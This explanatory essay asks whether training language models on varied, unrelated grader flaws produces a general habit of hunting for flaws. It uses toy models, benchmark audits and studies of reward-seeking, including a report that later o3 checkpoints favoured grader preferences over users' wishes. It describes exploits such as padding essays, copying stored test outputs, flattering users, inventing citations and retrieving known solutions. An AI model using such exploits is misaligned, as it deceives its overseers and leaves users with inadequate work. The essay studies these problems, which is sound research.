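# Do Varied, Unrelated Grader Errors Train a General Habit of Looking for Grader Errors?

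## What does it mean for grader errors to differ in content but share a kind?

Developers build a language model in two broad stages, first training a neural network to predict text from a very large collection and then training it further on particular tasks. One method for the further training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a test suite that runs the model's code, a rubric that lists what a good answer contains, a person, another language model, or a reward model, which is a network that predicts how much people would like an answer.

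Graders' mistakes are often unrelated. One grader overrates long essays, while another accepts any program that prints the expected numbers, however it got them. A model that learns to pad its essays cannot use that trick on the second grader, because padding does not help a program print the right numbers. It might still carry over the more general lesson that graders have flaws and that exploiting them raises its score.

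### How a score reinforces an exploit

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task. Five fail the tests and score 0. Two solve the problem and score 1. In the remaining attempt the model opens the file that holds the expected outputs, copies them into its program, and also scores 1. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each score with the group's average, here 3/8 or 0.375, and adjusts the network in proportion to the difference:

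change in weights ∝ (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

r is the score of an attempt, b is the average score, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives attempt y on task x. Each honest solution gets a push of +0.625, and each failure gets −0.375. The copied answer also gets +0.625, because the push depends only on the score.

The copy can gain more if the tests require a function name that the task description never mentions. All seven honest attempts then fail, the average score drops to 1/8, and the copy gets +0.875, the only positive update in the group.

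None of this can happen until the model finds a way to cheat by chance. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of reinforcement learning on fairly small models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for ways to cheat.

A grader error, or flaw, is a case in which the grader gives a high score to work that its designer would have marked down. An exploit is a specific action that gets a high score through a flaw, and reward hacking means getting high scores by exploits instead of by doing the task as intended. A task is hackable if its grader has a flaw that the model could exploit, and sound if its grader has no flaws. These definitions stay close to those in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), which calls a reward misspecified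 to the extent that it departs from what its designer actually prefers. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people who scored it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) formally defines when a grader can be hacked. Let J̃(π) be the average total score that behaviour π earns from the actual grader, and J(π) the average total score it would earn from a perfect one. The actual grader is unhackable if no change of behaviour that raises J̃ lowers J. Over all behaviours, including randomised ones, an imperfect grader meets that condition only if one of the two scores is the same whatever the model does. So nearly every imperfect grader can be hacked in principle, though how often training produces hacking is an empirical question.

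### Four graders and four useless tricks

Four invented tasks will serve as an example throughout.

| Task | What the designer wants | What the grader checks | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | A clear, well-argued essay | General impression, which rises with length | Pad the text |
| Coding | A program that works on any input | Whether outputs match a file that the model can open | Print the stored outputs |
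| Quiz | The true answer | Whether the answer pleases a user who has stated a belief | Agree with the user |
| Research summary | Claims that real sources support | How many citations the summary contains | Invent citations |

Learning one of these exploits does not help a model cheat on the other three tasks. A longer program passes no more tests, and a longer quiz answer that contradicts the user still displeases them. Only the coding task has a file of expected outputs to read, and only the quiz includes a stated belief to agree with. Invented citations lengthen an essay by a few words and do nothing for the quiz or the code.

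All of these flaws are plausible. Ngo and colleagues cite studies in which language models trained on human ratings learned to match a supervisor's stated views, whether or not those views were true. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists excess length and flattery among the most common exploits. The citation task is a simple version of a concern raised in the 2026 forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* that what a language model scores highly using a rubric is bound to differ somewhere from what makes a good answer.

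The content of an error is the particular thing the grader wrongly rewards, such as extra length. Its kind is what it has in common with other errors. The four errors differ completely in content, but in each case the grader checks less than the designer asked for. It rewards length instead of quality, a match on known inputs instead of a working program, the user's approval instead of truth, and a count instead of support.

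Wang and colleagues think this follows from how graders work. They describe a grader as a form of compression. The designer cares about many features of an answer, but the grader reduces them to one number, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. They discuss this loss in the three usual types of grader. Human ratings reduce varied preferences to a single scale, on which an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can win points. A language model used as a judge has its own blind spots. Automatic checkers look only at the final answer, not the steps that led to it.

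### From "tests can be read" to "graders have flaws"

How much two errors have in common depends on how broadly one describes them. The narrowest description of the flaw in the coding task is that this project keeps its expected outputs in a certain folder. A slightly broader one is that the model can read the tests. A still broader one is that the score depends on files the model can access, which also covers a task where the model could rewrite the tests. Broader again is "the grader checks less than was asked", which also covers the essay, the quiz and the summary. The broadest description is "graders have flaws".

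The survey by Wang and colleagues divides the same range into four levels by what the model exploits: surface features of the answer, shortcuts in the reasoning, weaknesses of the judge, and the surrounding files and tools. Padding and flattery fall at the surface level. Invented citations fit best with the shortcuts, where the survey places fabricated reasoning. Reading the expected outputs comes nearest to the level of files and tools, although the model alters nothing there. The essay and the quiz therefore share a kind, while each of the other two tasks has its own. Under the survey's most general description, all four tasks share a kind.

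A broader description of the errors covers more tasks but gives less guidance on each one. A model that has learned "tests can be read" can go straight to opening the tests, but one that has learned only "graders have flaws" has to search for the flaw. No single action works on all four tasks, so if training on them teaches a lesson that covers them all, that lesson has to be partly about searching.

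### The older argument and the reply

Earlier accounts of how bad scores lead to bad goals focused on errors that repeat. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum discussion, starts from a passage that describes the mistakes of human raters as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model can learn a regular mistake as though it were part of the task. Ngo and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that, all else equal, a model is more likely to learn goals that are "more consistently correlated with reward". If raters on many tasks reward answers that fit their own false beliefs, convincing the rater earns reward on all of those tasks, and training may make it one of the model's goals.

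By that reasoning, the four graders look fairly harmless. Padding raises scores only on essays, agreement raises them only on quizzes, and no goal is reinforced on all four tasks. But Ngo and colleagues do not conclude from the rule that only recurring errors can teach a general goal of pleasing the grader. They describe another route, in which a model that reasons about its own training learns to fixate on the feedback mechanism, whatever that mechanism rewards.

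Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, makes an argument that people could easily put in the same category. She imagines Alex, a very capable model that a company trains with human feedback on many kinds of task. But most of her examples involve errors that recur, such as a rater's fixed ideology. She writes that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by hiding what it had worked out about the solar system.

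But the argument does not require errors to recur. Cotra compares honest obedience with "playing the training game", which means making one's behaviour look as good as possible to the raters and disregarding their intent whenever that raises the score. The two strategies score equally if every task is sound. If a few tasks reward dishonesty, playing the training game scores higher, and Alex benefits from looking out for those tasks, which need have nothing else in common. However, her comparison assumes a model that understands its own training very well, and it ranks finished strategies by their scores. Reinforcement learning only strengthens what the model's attempts already contain, so it may never reach the higher-scoring strategy.

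The reply to the older argument is that the errors share a recurring pattern, in which a flaw exists and exploiting it is rewarded. The forum post gives the example of graders that demand details missing from the task description, so that a model can pass only by getting hold of the rubric and working to it. According to the post, a model in this position will learn "the general pattern of trying to gain access to the grader". Wang and colleagues' survey similarly calls isolated hacks "just instances of a general strategy". Neither claim rests on an experiment of its own. The post describes its guesses as speculative, and the survey presents its claim as part of a hypothesis.

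The reply can use the older argument's own rule, which favours the lesson more consistently correlated with reward. "Write more" earns reward on one task in four, while "find out what this grader checks and supply that" earns it on all four. However, a plain list (pad essays, copy outputs, agree in quizzes, invent citations) also earns reward on all four, and the model can follow it without looking for flaws. Training could also favour honest effort, since good work usually earns a decent score. Which of these it favours depends on conditions that can be stated formally, including how many separate flaws a model would have to memorise. The list and the general lesson earn the same scores on the four original tasks, so telling them apart requires testing the model on a new task.

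### Four things a model might have learned

Let the unfamiliar task be to clean up a messy table of customer records, with a grader that checks only whether the result has the right number of rows. Filling the table with blank rows is then a held-out exploit, meaning an exploit type that was absent from training and that serves only to test what carries over. Experiments on transfer, beginning with models that researchers fine-tuned on varied minor exploits, follow this pattern. Training on the essay, the code, the quiz and the summary could have left the model in any of four conditions, which run from the least general to the most:

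- It has learned isolated tricks. It pads essays and invents citations, and it cleans the table as it would have done before training.
- It has a toolkit of exploits, a collection of tricks that it uses where they fit. It may check whether someone left a finished table in the folder, because copying a stored answer has worked before. If there is none, it cleans the records.
- It has a flaw-seeking disposition, a general tendency to look for weaknesses in whatever grader is at hand. It investigates how the checking works, discovers the row count, and fills in blanks.
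- It is reward-seeking: it aims at the score itself, whether or not that takes an exploit. Once it finds that only rows count, it too fills in blanks. Give it a sound grader and it cleans the table carefully, because careful work is then what scores.

Blank rows alone would not show which of the last two conditions the model is in. Testing it with a sound grader helps to tell them apart, because a flaw-seeking model would keep probing the grader for weaknesses, while a reward-seeking model would have no reason to once honest work was the surest route to reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a forum post on the motives that training selects, says people often conflate reward-hacking behaviour with the motive behind it. The behaviour could come from a wish for reward, a wish to appear successful, or a mix of smaller drives.

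Reward-seeking is not obviously the least likely of the four, though it may sound the most exotic. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about how to achieve other ends. That is a reason to test for it, but not evidence that current training produces it. Emergent misalignment, in which broad bad behaviour appears after training on a narrow fault, is a separate question, because a model could look for flaws in every grader it meets and otherwise behave well.

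### How common flawed graders are

The best public counts of grader errors come from coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for measuring finished models. OpenAI stopped using one of them, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, which has a model add a feature to a real software project and then runs tests on the result. OpenAI had withdrawn that recommendation by July 2026.

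OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 of these, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A forum user separately audited the whole set in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

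OpenAI sorted these defects into four kinds: tests that insist on unstated details, prompts that leave out requirements, prompts that mislead, and tests that check too little. Only the last kind lets incomplete work pass, so most of the defects are not grader errors in the sense used here. The agents found tests that check too little in 4.1% of the benchmark (roughly 30 tasks), and the engineers named them as the main issue in 9.4% (roughly 69). The other defects mostly make good work fail. They still matter, because when honest attempts at a task fail, only a copied answer would be reinforced.

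The 4.1% and 9.4% are probably underestimates of what a model could exploit. The audit relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a lenient test produces few of those. OpenAI's four categories also leave out answers that a model can look up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. This is a real case of the coding task in the example. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a larger count from Cursor, a maker of coding tools, which had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on the same benchmark. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution.

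Unlike training rewards, though, benchmark scores do not normally change the model, and no comparable public audit covers the graders that AI companies train on. Those graders could be better than the benchmark graders. The forum post quotes Sara Price of Anthropic, who says the company's main defence against reward hacks has been to strengthen its environments, and the post supposes that the share of leaky ones is falling. But the training graders could also be worse, since the post reports that about a third of the official solutions in the FrontierMath benchmark contained an error, even though expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. The post considers FrontierMath more carefully made than the typical training environment.

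At least one flaw in a real training grader has been documented. Rogero retells OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. A reward model that OpenAI had built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to fine-tune new models, which learned to do the same.

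## When would unrelated flaws train one habit of looking for flaws?

On the four example tasks, a list of separate tricks earns the same scores as a habit of checking how each grader works. Three simple models help show when training would favor the habit. The first follows how changes to the network add up over many tasks, the second compares the effort of looking for a flaw with the likely gain, and the third covers what a learner can infer about graders it has never seen. All three are illustrations with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted them to a real network.

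### How small shared changes add up

Each time reinforcement learning rewards an exploit, it changes the network's weights. Suppose the change from hackable task i has two parts:

change from task i = a·u + b·v_i

Here u is a direction in weight space that makes the model more inclined to examine its grader, and it is the same for every hackable task. The direction v_i is specific to task i, and might stand for padding essays or reading a folder of expected outputs. The sizes of the two parts are a and b. All the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The right angles represent the exploits having unrelated content.

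After K hackable tasks, the changes add up to K·a·u + b·(v_1 + … + v_K). The effect on any one task is the dot product of this sum with that task's own a·u + b·v. On a new task, v matches none of the earlier directions, so only the shared part contributes and the effect is K·a². On a task from training, the effect is K·a² + b².

Let a = 0.2 and b = 1, so that the specific part of each change is five times as large as the shared part. Two tasks' changes then have a cosine of a²/(a² + b²), or about 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same direction, so anyone comparing them would probably conclude that they were unrelated. Yet after training on 100 such tasks, the effect is 4 on a new task and 5 on a trained one, because the shared parts all point the same way and add up, while the specific parts point in 100 different directions.

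These effects can be read as changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the model originally tries an exploit in 1% of attempts, training on a single hackable task raises that to 2.8% on the same task and barely changes it on a new one. After training on 100 tasks, the rate is about 60% on trained tasks and 36% on new ones.

Variety matters because reinforcement learning stops changing the model once an exploit is reliable. If all eight attempts in a group copy the expected outputs, every score equals the average and the model isn't updated. Suppose this happens when the effect on a trained task reaches about 5. Training on one exploit reaches that point after five updates, when the effect on a new task is only 0.2. Training on a hundred different exploits, with one update each, also brings the effect on every trained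 task to about 5, but the effect on a new task is 4.

Most training tasks presumably have sound graders, and these tasks weaken the habit, because an attempt that spends effort examining a sound grader may score lower than one that spends it on the task. The 100 hackable tasks add 100 × 0.2 = 20 to the shared part. If there are also 900 sound tasks and each subtracts d = 0.02, they remove 18, leaving 2. The effect on a new task then falls from 4 to 0.4, and on a trained task from 5 to 1.4. The habit grows only if the hackable share of tasks exceeds d/(a + d), where a = 0.2 is the amount each hackable task adds. With these numbers, that threshold is about 9%.

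Sound tasks might discourage reward-seeking much less than flaw-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what its grader rewards gets high scores, so training does not penalise it. The study concludes that adding more kinds of task would not be enough to remove reward-seeking. In the model above, d would be close to zero for reward-seeking and larger for flaw-seeking.

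The weakest assumption is that u exists. If a = 0, no number of tasks produces transfer. The shared part might also be something other than a habit of looking for flaws, such as a greater willingness to hand in work the model knows is inadequate.

The model also unrealistically treats every update as the same size. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes the updates on a single task more accurately. The push on an action is proportional to the probability that the AI being trained tries it, multiplied by the action's advantage, which is how far its score exceeds the average. In the paper's example, honest work succeeds 80% of the time and hacking always succeeds. If both approaches start out equally likely, the AI learns to hack. If hacking starts out rare, the AI first learns to work honestly but switches to hacking with enough further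 training.

For example, suppose the model works honestly in 50% of attempts, hacks in 1% and fails in the rest. The average score is 0.41. The push towards honest work is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.41), or about 0.195, which is about 33 times the push towards hacking, 0.01 × (1 − 0.41), or about 0.006. Once the model works honestly in 98% of attempts and hacks in the other 2%, the average is 0.804. Honest work now scores slightly below average, so only hacking gets a positive push.

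So a hackable task may contribute nothing to the shared part for a long time, because the model never tries the exploit. But each flaw the model finds could make the next one easier to find, which the simple sum leaves out. If a model tries an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has about a 0.8% chance of including it. If earlier tasks have raised the rate to one in 50, the chance is about 15%. Geodesic's analysis covers only one task and lists the number and diversity of tasks as an open extension.

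### When looking for a flaw pays

Whether training strengthens a habit of looking depends on whether attempts that look score higher on average. Let p be the share of tasks with flawed graders, s the chance that looking uncovers the flaw, G the extra score from exploiting it, and c the score that the model loses by looking. The cost might come from having fewer steps left for the work itself, or from a penalty on long answers. An attempt that looks gains p·s·G on average and loses c, so looking pays when

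p > c / (s·G)

Suppose c = 0.06, s = 0.5 and G = 0.6, the gain if an exploit scores 1 on tasks where honest work averages 0.4. The threshold is then 0.06/0.3 = 0.2. If one grader in ten is flawed, looking adds an average of 0.03 per task but subtracts 0.06, so training discourages it. If three in ten are flawed, looking adds 0.09, so training encourages it. The scores have this effect without the model doing the calculation.

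The gain is largest on tasks where honest work fails. If the tests require details missing from the task description, so that no honest attempt passes, G rises to 1 and the threshold drops to 0.12.

A visible cue has a much larger effect. Højmark and colleagues note that coding tasks often contain clear cues about what the grader checks, such as which unit tests must pass. Suppose one grader in ten is flawed, and a readable test folder appears in 90% of tasks with flawed graders and 10% of tasks with sound ones. A model that looks only when it sees the folder will look in 18% of tasks. Its average penalty for looking falls from 0.06 per task to about 0.011, and it still examines nine of every ten flawed graders, for an average gain of 0.027. Its net gain is about 0.016 per task, whereas a model that always looks loses 0.03.

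With this cue, looking for flaws becomes worthwhile once about 2.7% of graders are flawed, rather than 20%. Both estimates of the share of overly lenient tests in SWE-Bench Pro fall between these two thresholds. Under these invented numbers, if training tasks had similar rates, looking everywhere would not be worthwhile, but looking only when the cue appears would be.

At low rates, training would therefore favour a narrow habit. Learning to open test folders gives a model no reason to examine a quiz grader, which has no folder. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. They suggest that in ordinary chat a model might rely on rough ideas of what pleases users, yet reason explicitly about graders on tasks that resemble its training environments.

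The conclusion depends heavily on c. If training doesn't penalize extra steps or extra text, c is almost zero, and even a very small share of flawed graders makes looking for flaws worthwhile. The inequality also applies only once the model has tried looking.

### Learning what graders are like

A model that has seen many flawed graders might come to expect flaws in the next one. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) studies this kind of learning in psychology. It begins with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which someone opens several bags of marbles and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white. The person then draws one black marble from a new bag. One marble would normally reveal little about the rest, but after the earlier bags it is reasonable to guess that they are black too. The person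 has learned a general rule that each bag holds a single colour, and Goodman called such a rule an overhypothesis.

Kemp and colleagues built a statistical learner that works at several levels. The lowest level estimates the mix of colours in each bag, and the next estimates how uniform bags tend to be and the average mix across all of them. Each marble updates both levels. After ten all-black and ten all-white bags, followed by one black marble from a new bag, the learner estimates that about 99% of the new bag is black. For comparison, they built a second learner with fixed assumptions about bags in general. It estimates 75%, whatever the first twenty bags contained.

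Like the second learner, a model that stores only separate facts about each grader has no expectations about a new one, whereas a model that also learns about graders in general does.

Suppose the learner's initial belief about the share of flawed graders is a Beta(1,9) distribution, as if it had already seen one flawed grader and nine sound ones. Its estimate is 1/10, or 0.1. It then meets 20 graders, of which 8 are flawed. The belief becomes Beta(9,21) and the estimate rises to 9/30, or 0.3. That is above the threshold of 0.2 from the previous model, so looking for a flaw in the next grader is now worthwhile, whatever that grader checks.

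The result depends on whether the learner pools its counts across tasks and on how strong its initial belief is. If it keeps separate counts for essays, code, quizzes and summaries, its estimate for the grader that checks a table of customer records stays at 0.1 despite the 8 flaws. A learner that starts from Beta(10,90) also begins with an estimate of 0.1, but the same 8 flaws in 20 graders raise it only to 18/120, or 0.15, which is still too low to give it a reason to look for flaws.

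The marbles also show that two rules can fit the same experience but differ on a new case. Someone who has seen only black bags and white bags might conclude that every bag holds one colour, or that every bag is either all black or all white. If the first marble from a new bag is green, the first rule predicts that the rest are green, and the second predicts nothing useful. For a model trained on the four example tasks, filling a table with blank rows is a new case like the green marble. The rule "graders have flaws" covers it, but "graders overrate length, leave answers readable, reward agreement or count citations" does not, although both rules fit the training tasks equally well. To let their learner handle new colours and shapes, Kemp and colleagues had to allow for more possibilities than appeared in its training data, and to assume that it could recognise an unfamiliar shape as a shape.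 A language model would similarly have to recognise an unfamiliar flaw as a flaw.

Kemp and colleagues also gave their learner 64 marbles from single-coloured bags and varied the number of bags. It best learned the general rule, that each bag holds one colour, when it saw two marbles from each of 32 bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, it became almost certain about those two bags but could infer little about bags in general. One marble from each of 64 bags taught it nothing about uniformity, because it takes at least two marbles to see whether a bag's colours match. If bags stand for training environments and marbles for tasks, a few tasks from each of many environments would teach more about graders in general than many tasks from a few environments. Even one task per environment would show how common flaws are, but not whether a flaw in one task predicts a flaw in the next task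 from the same environment.

A learner can also pick up a general pattern before it learns the specifics. When the learner saw two marbles from each of 32 bags and most pairs were mixed, it became fairly sure about the overall pattern but remained unsure about each bag. By analogy, a model could come to expect flaws before it had mastered any particular exploit.

Young children do something similar. Kemp and colleagues describe an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning four invented names, each for two objects that shared a shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The researchers then showed the children a new object with a new name and asked them to pick another of the same category from three objects. The children chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat experiment. Children that young do not normally favour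 shape on this test. A group that had handled the same objects without hearing names did not extend the rule to new categories, a difference the statistical learner does not predict. What a learner generalises can therefore depend on how the examples are presented as well as on their statistics.

Kemp and colleagues describe what a rational learner should conclude, but they do not propose a mechanism by which a mind or a network would reach that conclusion. Reinforcement learning does not count flawed graders. Expecting flaws also changes nothing unless the model acts on that expectation, so their account needs the previous one to connect belief to behaviour.

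### The case for memorising each task

The model could instead learn a separate good action for each type of task, with no general habit. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post on when reinforcement learning should produce reward-seeking, describes the extreme version as a look-up table of good actions for every training environment. A model with such a table could earn top scores without representing the idea of a score.

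The table probably has an early advantage. Geodesic shows that when two actions earn the same top score, the one that starts out more likely is reinforced more, which widens its lead. A newly trained language model already writes long answers and agrees with people fairly often, but it probably seldom investigates how an essay is scored. If it can arrive at padding either directly or by investigating the scoring, the direct route gets most of the reinforcement.

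*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a related effect in a mathematical model of group-based reinforcement learning, where the process is winner-take-all. In one regime the bad answer almost surely takes over, and on the boundary between regimes the probabilities don't change. The winning answers on different tasks don't need a common cause in this process.

Researchers who expect general motives to emerge usually start from the behavioral selection model. *Physics of RL* summarises it as the claim that a pattern of thinking that goes along with high reward becomes more common during reinforcement learning. The patterns can be narrow, such as "agree with the user", or broad, such as "work out what the grader wants". Every task on which a broad pattern scores well strengthens it, which is the reasoning behind the shared direction u. But a narrow pattern may be easier to learn, and the selection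 model alone does not determine which effect is larger.

### How many environments would it take?

*Physics of RL* tries to answer that with a toy model. It sorts every attempt into one of two types, depending on whether the model reasoned about getting reward. In any one environment, let z be the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, x the average score when the model reasons that way, and y the average score when it does not. The expected score is

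R = z·x + (1 − z)·y

The post calls y the local skill because it consists of rules of thumb that work in one environment and may be useless elsewhere. Training can increase all three quantities. It raises z when x is greater than y, and improves each skill in proportion to how often the model uses it.

Suppose that z = 0.01, x = 0.6 and y = 0.3. Reward-seeking scores twice as well as local skill, but the model rarely tries it. If training follows the gradient of R, and a sigmoid keeps each quantity between 0 and 1, the push on z is z(1 − z)(x − y), or about 0.003. The push on local skill is (1 − z)·y(1 − y), or about 0.21, which is 70 times as large. Local skill can therefore catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. If it does, training no longer favours reward-seeking, and the model ends up with the look-up table.

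Reward-seeking can still win in a single environment if it starts with a large enough advantage in score and local skill improves slowly enough. It can also win if it starts with no advantage but improves quickly enough to overtake local skill.

Adding environments changes the balance between reward-seeking and local skill if what the model learns in one environment carries over to others. Suppose that reward-seeking reasoning transfers fully and local skill does not transfer at all. With 70 environments of the kind just described, training would at first push equally hard on both. If the model started out reasoning about reward in only one attempt in 1,000, equal pushes would require about 700 environments. These figures cover only the start of training, whereas the post covers all of it, but they show the same pattern as its main result. The smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking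 prevails, which the post calls the critical diversity, rises as the initial probability of reward-seeking falls. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log graph. So if training keeps adding environments, making reward-seeking rarer at the start delays it but does not prevent it.

The post repeats the exercise with environments that differ from one another, simulated as points in a space where skills and habits transfer more easily between nearby points. Reward-seeking again increases with the number of environments, provided it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skill.

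Both conditions are doubtful when the habit is looking for flaws. The post is about reward-seeking, which under its assumptions is always a good strategy for a model capable enough to work out what the grader rewards, as long as extra reasoning has no downside. The post notes that much of its argument would apply to any pattern of thought that helps on a large enough part of training. Looking for flaws helps only on hackable tasks and has a downside on the rest. Its average advantage is p·s·G − c, the same quantity as before. If that is negative, then in this model adding environments strengthens local skill and weakens the habit.

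Transfer is the other uncertain condition. A commenter on the post agreed that reinforcement learning on diverse tasks might favour generally useful patterns, but only if the updates transfer. The commenter also thought it quite plausible that context-specific drives make the best strategies easier to notice and learn.

*Physics of RL* acknowledges other simplifications. It treats reward-seeking as all or nothing and as a single quantity, and it assumes that transfer between environments adds linearly. It also assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary means does not help a reward-seeker do that task, though in reality a model that had learned to write better code would do so whatever its motive. The post has no experimental results, but it proposes testing the idea on small language models that researchers have first trained to reason about reward occasionally. They would run reinforcement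 learning on each environment separately, measure how much of the skill and the reasoning transfers, and then train on larger and larger sets of environments to see whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting point.

### Does a general aim save the network anything?

Some critics object that breadth alone is not enough to make a network learn a general aim. On this view, a network learns such an aim only if it compresses the policy, so that the network can store the right behaviour more compactly than as a collection of separate rules. An aim such as "seek reward" might add little beyond "do well on evaluations", which is a small part of what a model needs in order to do well. The aim might therefore provide too little compression for the network to learn it.

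The objection can be written as a budget. Let m be the cost of storing one exploit on its own and L the cost of storing the general aim. A model with the aim still has to store some details about each task, at a cost of r. The aim is cheaper over K tasks when

L + K·r < K·m, or K > L / (m − r)

If L = 200, m = 10 and r = 8, the aim saves 2 units per task, so the total savings equal L after 100 tasks. If r = 9.5, this takes 400 tasks. If r = 10, the aim saves nothing, however many tasks there are.

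The essay task shows what r depends on. If the model can read the rubric, or can try several drafts and see how each one scores, it can discover that length counts and needs to store very little about essays. Without such access, it can know that this grader overrates length only by remembering it from training. The model then has to store "pad essays" anyway, and the general aim is one more thing to store.

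A comment on *Physics of RL* raises the same issue and asks for the toy model to account for how hard each skill is to learn. The commenter argues that if reward-seeking generalises well and local skills do not, training should produce reward-seeking however rare it is at the start, because one general skill is much easier to learn than many local ones. But if reward-seeking depends on local skill in every environment, training should not produce it. The commenter adds that a skill can be general without being reward-seeking, since arithmetic also works in many environments. The same could be said of reading instructions carefully or checking one's own work, which often earn a good score and compete with flaw-seeking as general habits that are easy to learn.

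The compression objection is strongest where the model has to memorise each flaw. It is weaker where the model can find flaws while it works, because it can then search for them instead of storing the details. The objection also doesn't account for how the model discovers exploits. A network has to find an exploit before it can store it, and a model that examines its graders will find more of them. A network might therefore acquire the habit because it uncovers exploits during training, even if a list of those exploits would take up less room afterwards. Large networks may have room for both the habit and the list.

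### What each side predicts

The two accounts predict different results on held-out exploits.

| Change to training | If a general habit forms | If the model memorises actions |
|---|---|---|
| More variety in the flaws, same number of hackable tasks | More use of held-out exploits | No more use of held-out exploits, and less practice at each known one |
| More hackable tasks, all different | Use of held-out exploits rises towards the rate on trained tasks | The model learns more exploits but uses no more held-out ones |
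| More sound tasks, same number of hackable ones | Use of held-out exploits falls, and can disappear | Little change on trained hackable tasks |
| A more capable model | More use of held-out exploits, if finding flaws gets easier faster than honest work improves | More exploits remembered, with no greater tendency to look for new ones |

How to interpret a negative result depends on the number of hackable tasks. With a = 0.2 and b = 1, the effect on a new task reaches half the effect on a trained one only after 25 hackable tasks. After five, the effect is 0.2 on a new task and 1.2 on a trained one, and a small experiment could easily miss an effect one-sixth the size. When models discovered varied hacks themselves during reinforcement learning, they learned a collection of exploits. That fits memorisation better, but it would also fit a general habit that had too few tasks to develop.

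Changing the share of sound tasks gives a cleaner comparison. In the additive model, 900 sound tasks cut the effect on a new hackable task by nine-tenths. If a model had instead memorised a trick for each hackable task, adding sound tasks of other types would probably do little to remove those tricks. An experimenter could hold the hackable tasks fixed, add sound ones, and see whether the use of held-out exploits falls. The result would be harder to interpret for a reward-seeking model, which does well on sound tasks and so might keep seeking reward after they are added.

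Capability affects the prediction in two opposite ways. If a better model finds flaws 90% of the time instead of 50%, the share of graders that must be flawed for looking for flaws to raise the expected score falls from 20% to about 11%. But a better model also does more of the tasks properly. If its honest score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, an exploit adds only 0.3, and the threshold goes back up to about 22%. Greater capability therefore lowers the threshold overall only if the training tasks get harder along with the model, or if many graders reject honest work. On the compression account, a more capable model should benefit more from a general aim, because it can work out the details of each task.

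Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with both training and capability. Following the grader's preferences is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, so they expect longer training to make models more likely to discover it. They also expect models that better understand their own situation to discover it sooner, even with the same amount of training. They found some support for the first prediction in successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On some coding and alignment tasks, later versions more often did what they believed the grader preferred rather than what users or developers wanted.

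That rise fits the argument for a general habit, but it comes from one training run in which the number of updates and the model's ability increased together. The researchers did not vary how many graders were flawed or how different the flaws were. A model can also follow a grader's preferences closely without looking for its mistakes, so the o3 result is more direct evidence about reward-seeking than about flaw-seeking.

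## Do models fine-tuned on varied minor exploits find new ones?

The easiest way to test a model on held-out exploits is supervised fine-tuning. An experimenter trains the model on answers that exploit several flawed graders, so it doesn't have to discover any exploits itself, and then tests it on tasks whose graders have other flaws. Several groups have run versions of this experiment, which differ most in how closely the test exploits resemble the training ones.

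### From flattery to rigged code

In May 2024, researchers published what they called the first study of whether reward hacking generalises. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and built eight sets of multiple-choice questions in which a bad answer earns a high score.

| Use | Question | Answer that scores |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A user states an opinion and asks whether the model shares it | Agree |
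| Training | A user states a false belief and asks a factual question about it | Confirm the belief |
| Training | A person asks about something that changed while they weren't looking | Describe it as the person last saw it |
| Training | A quiz question shows how many points the grader will give each option | Pick the option with the most points, true or not |
| Test | The model can act honestly or win people's approval | For example, advertise jeans on retouched models |
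| Test | The model can act honestly or earn itself a reward | For example, submit someone else's building plans as an original design |
| Test | The model chooses between two programs, and one of the three tests is wrong | Pick the program that only recognises the test inputs |
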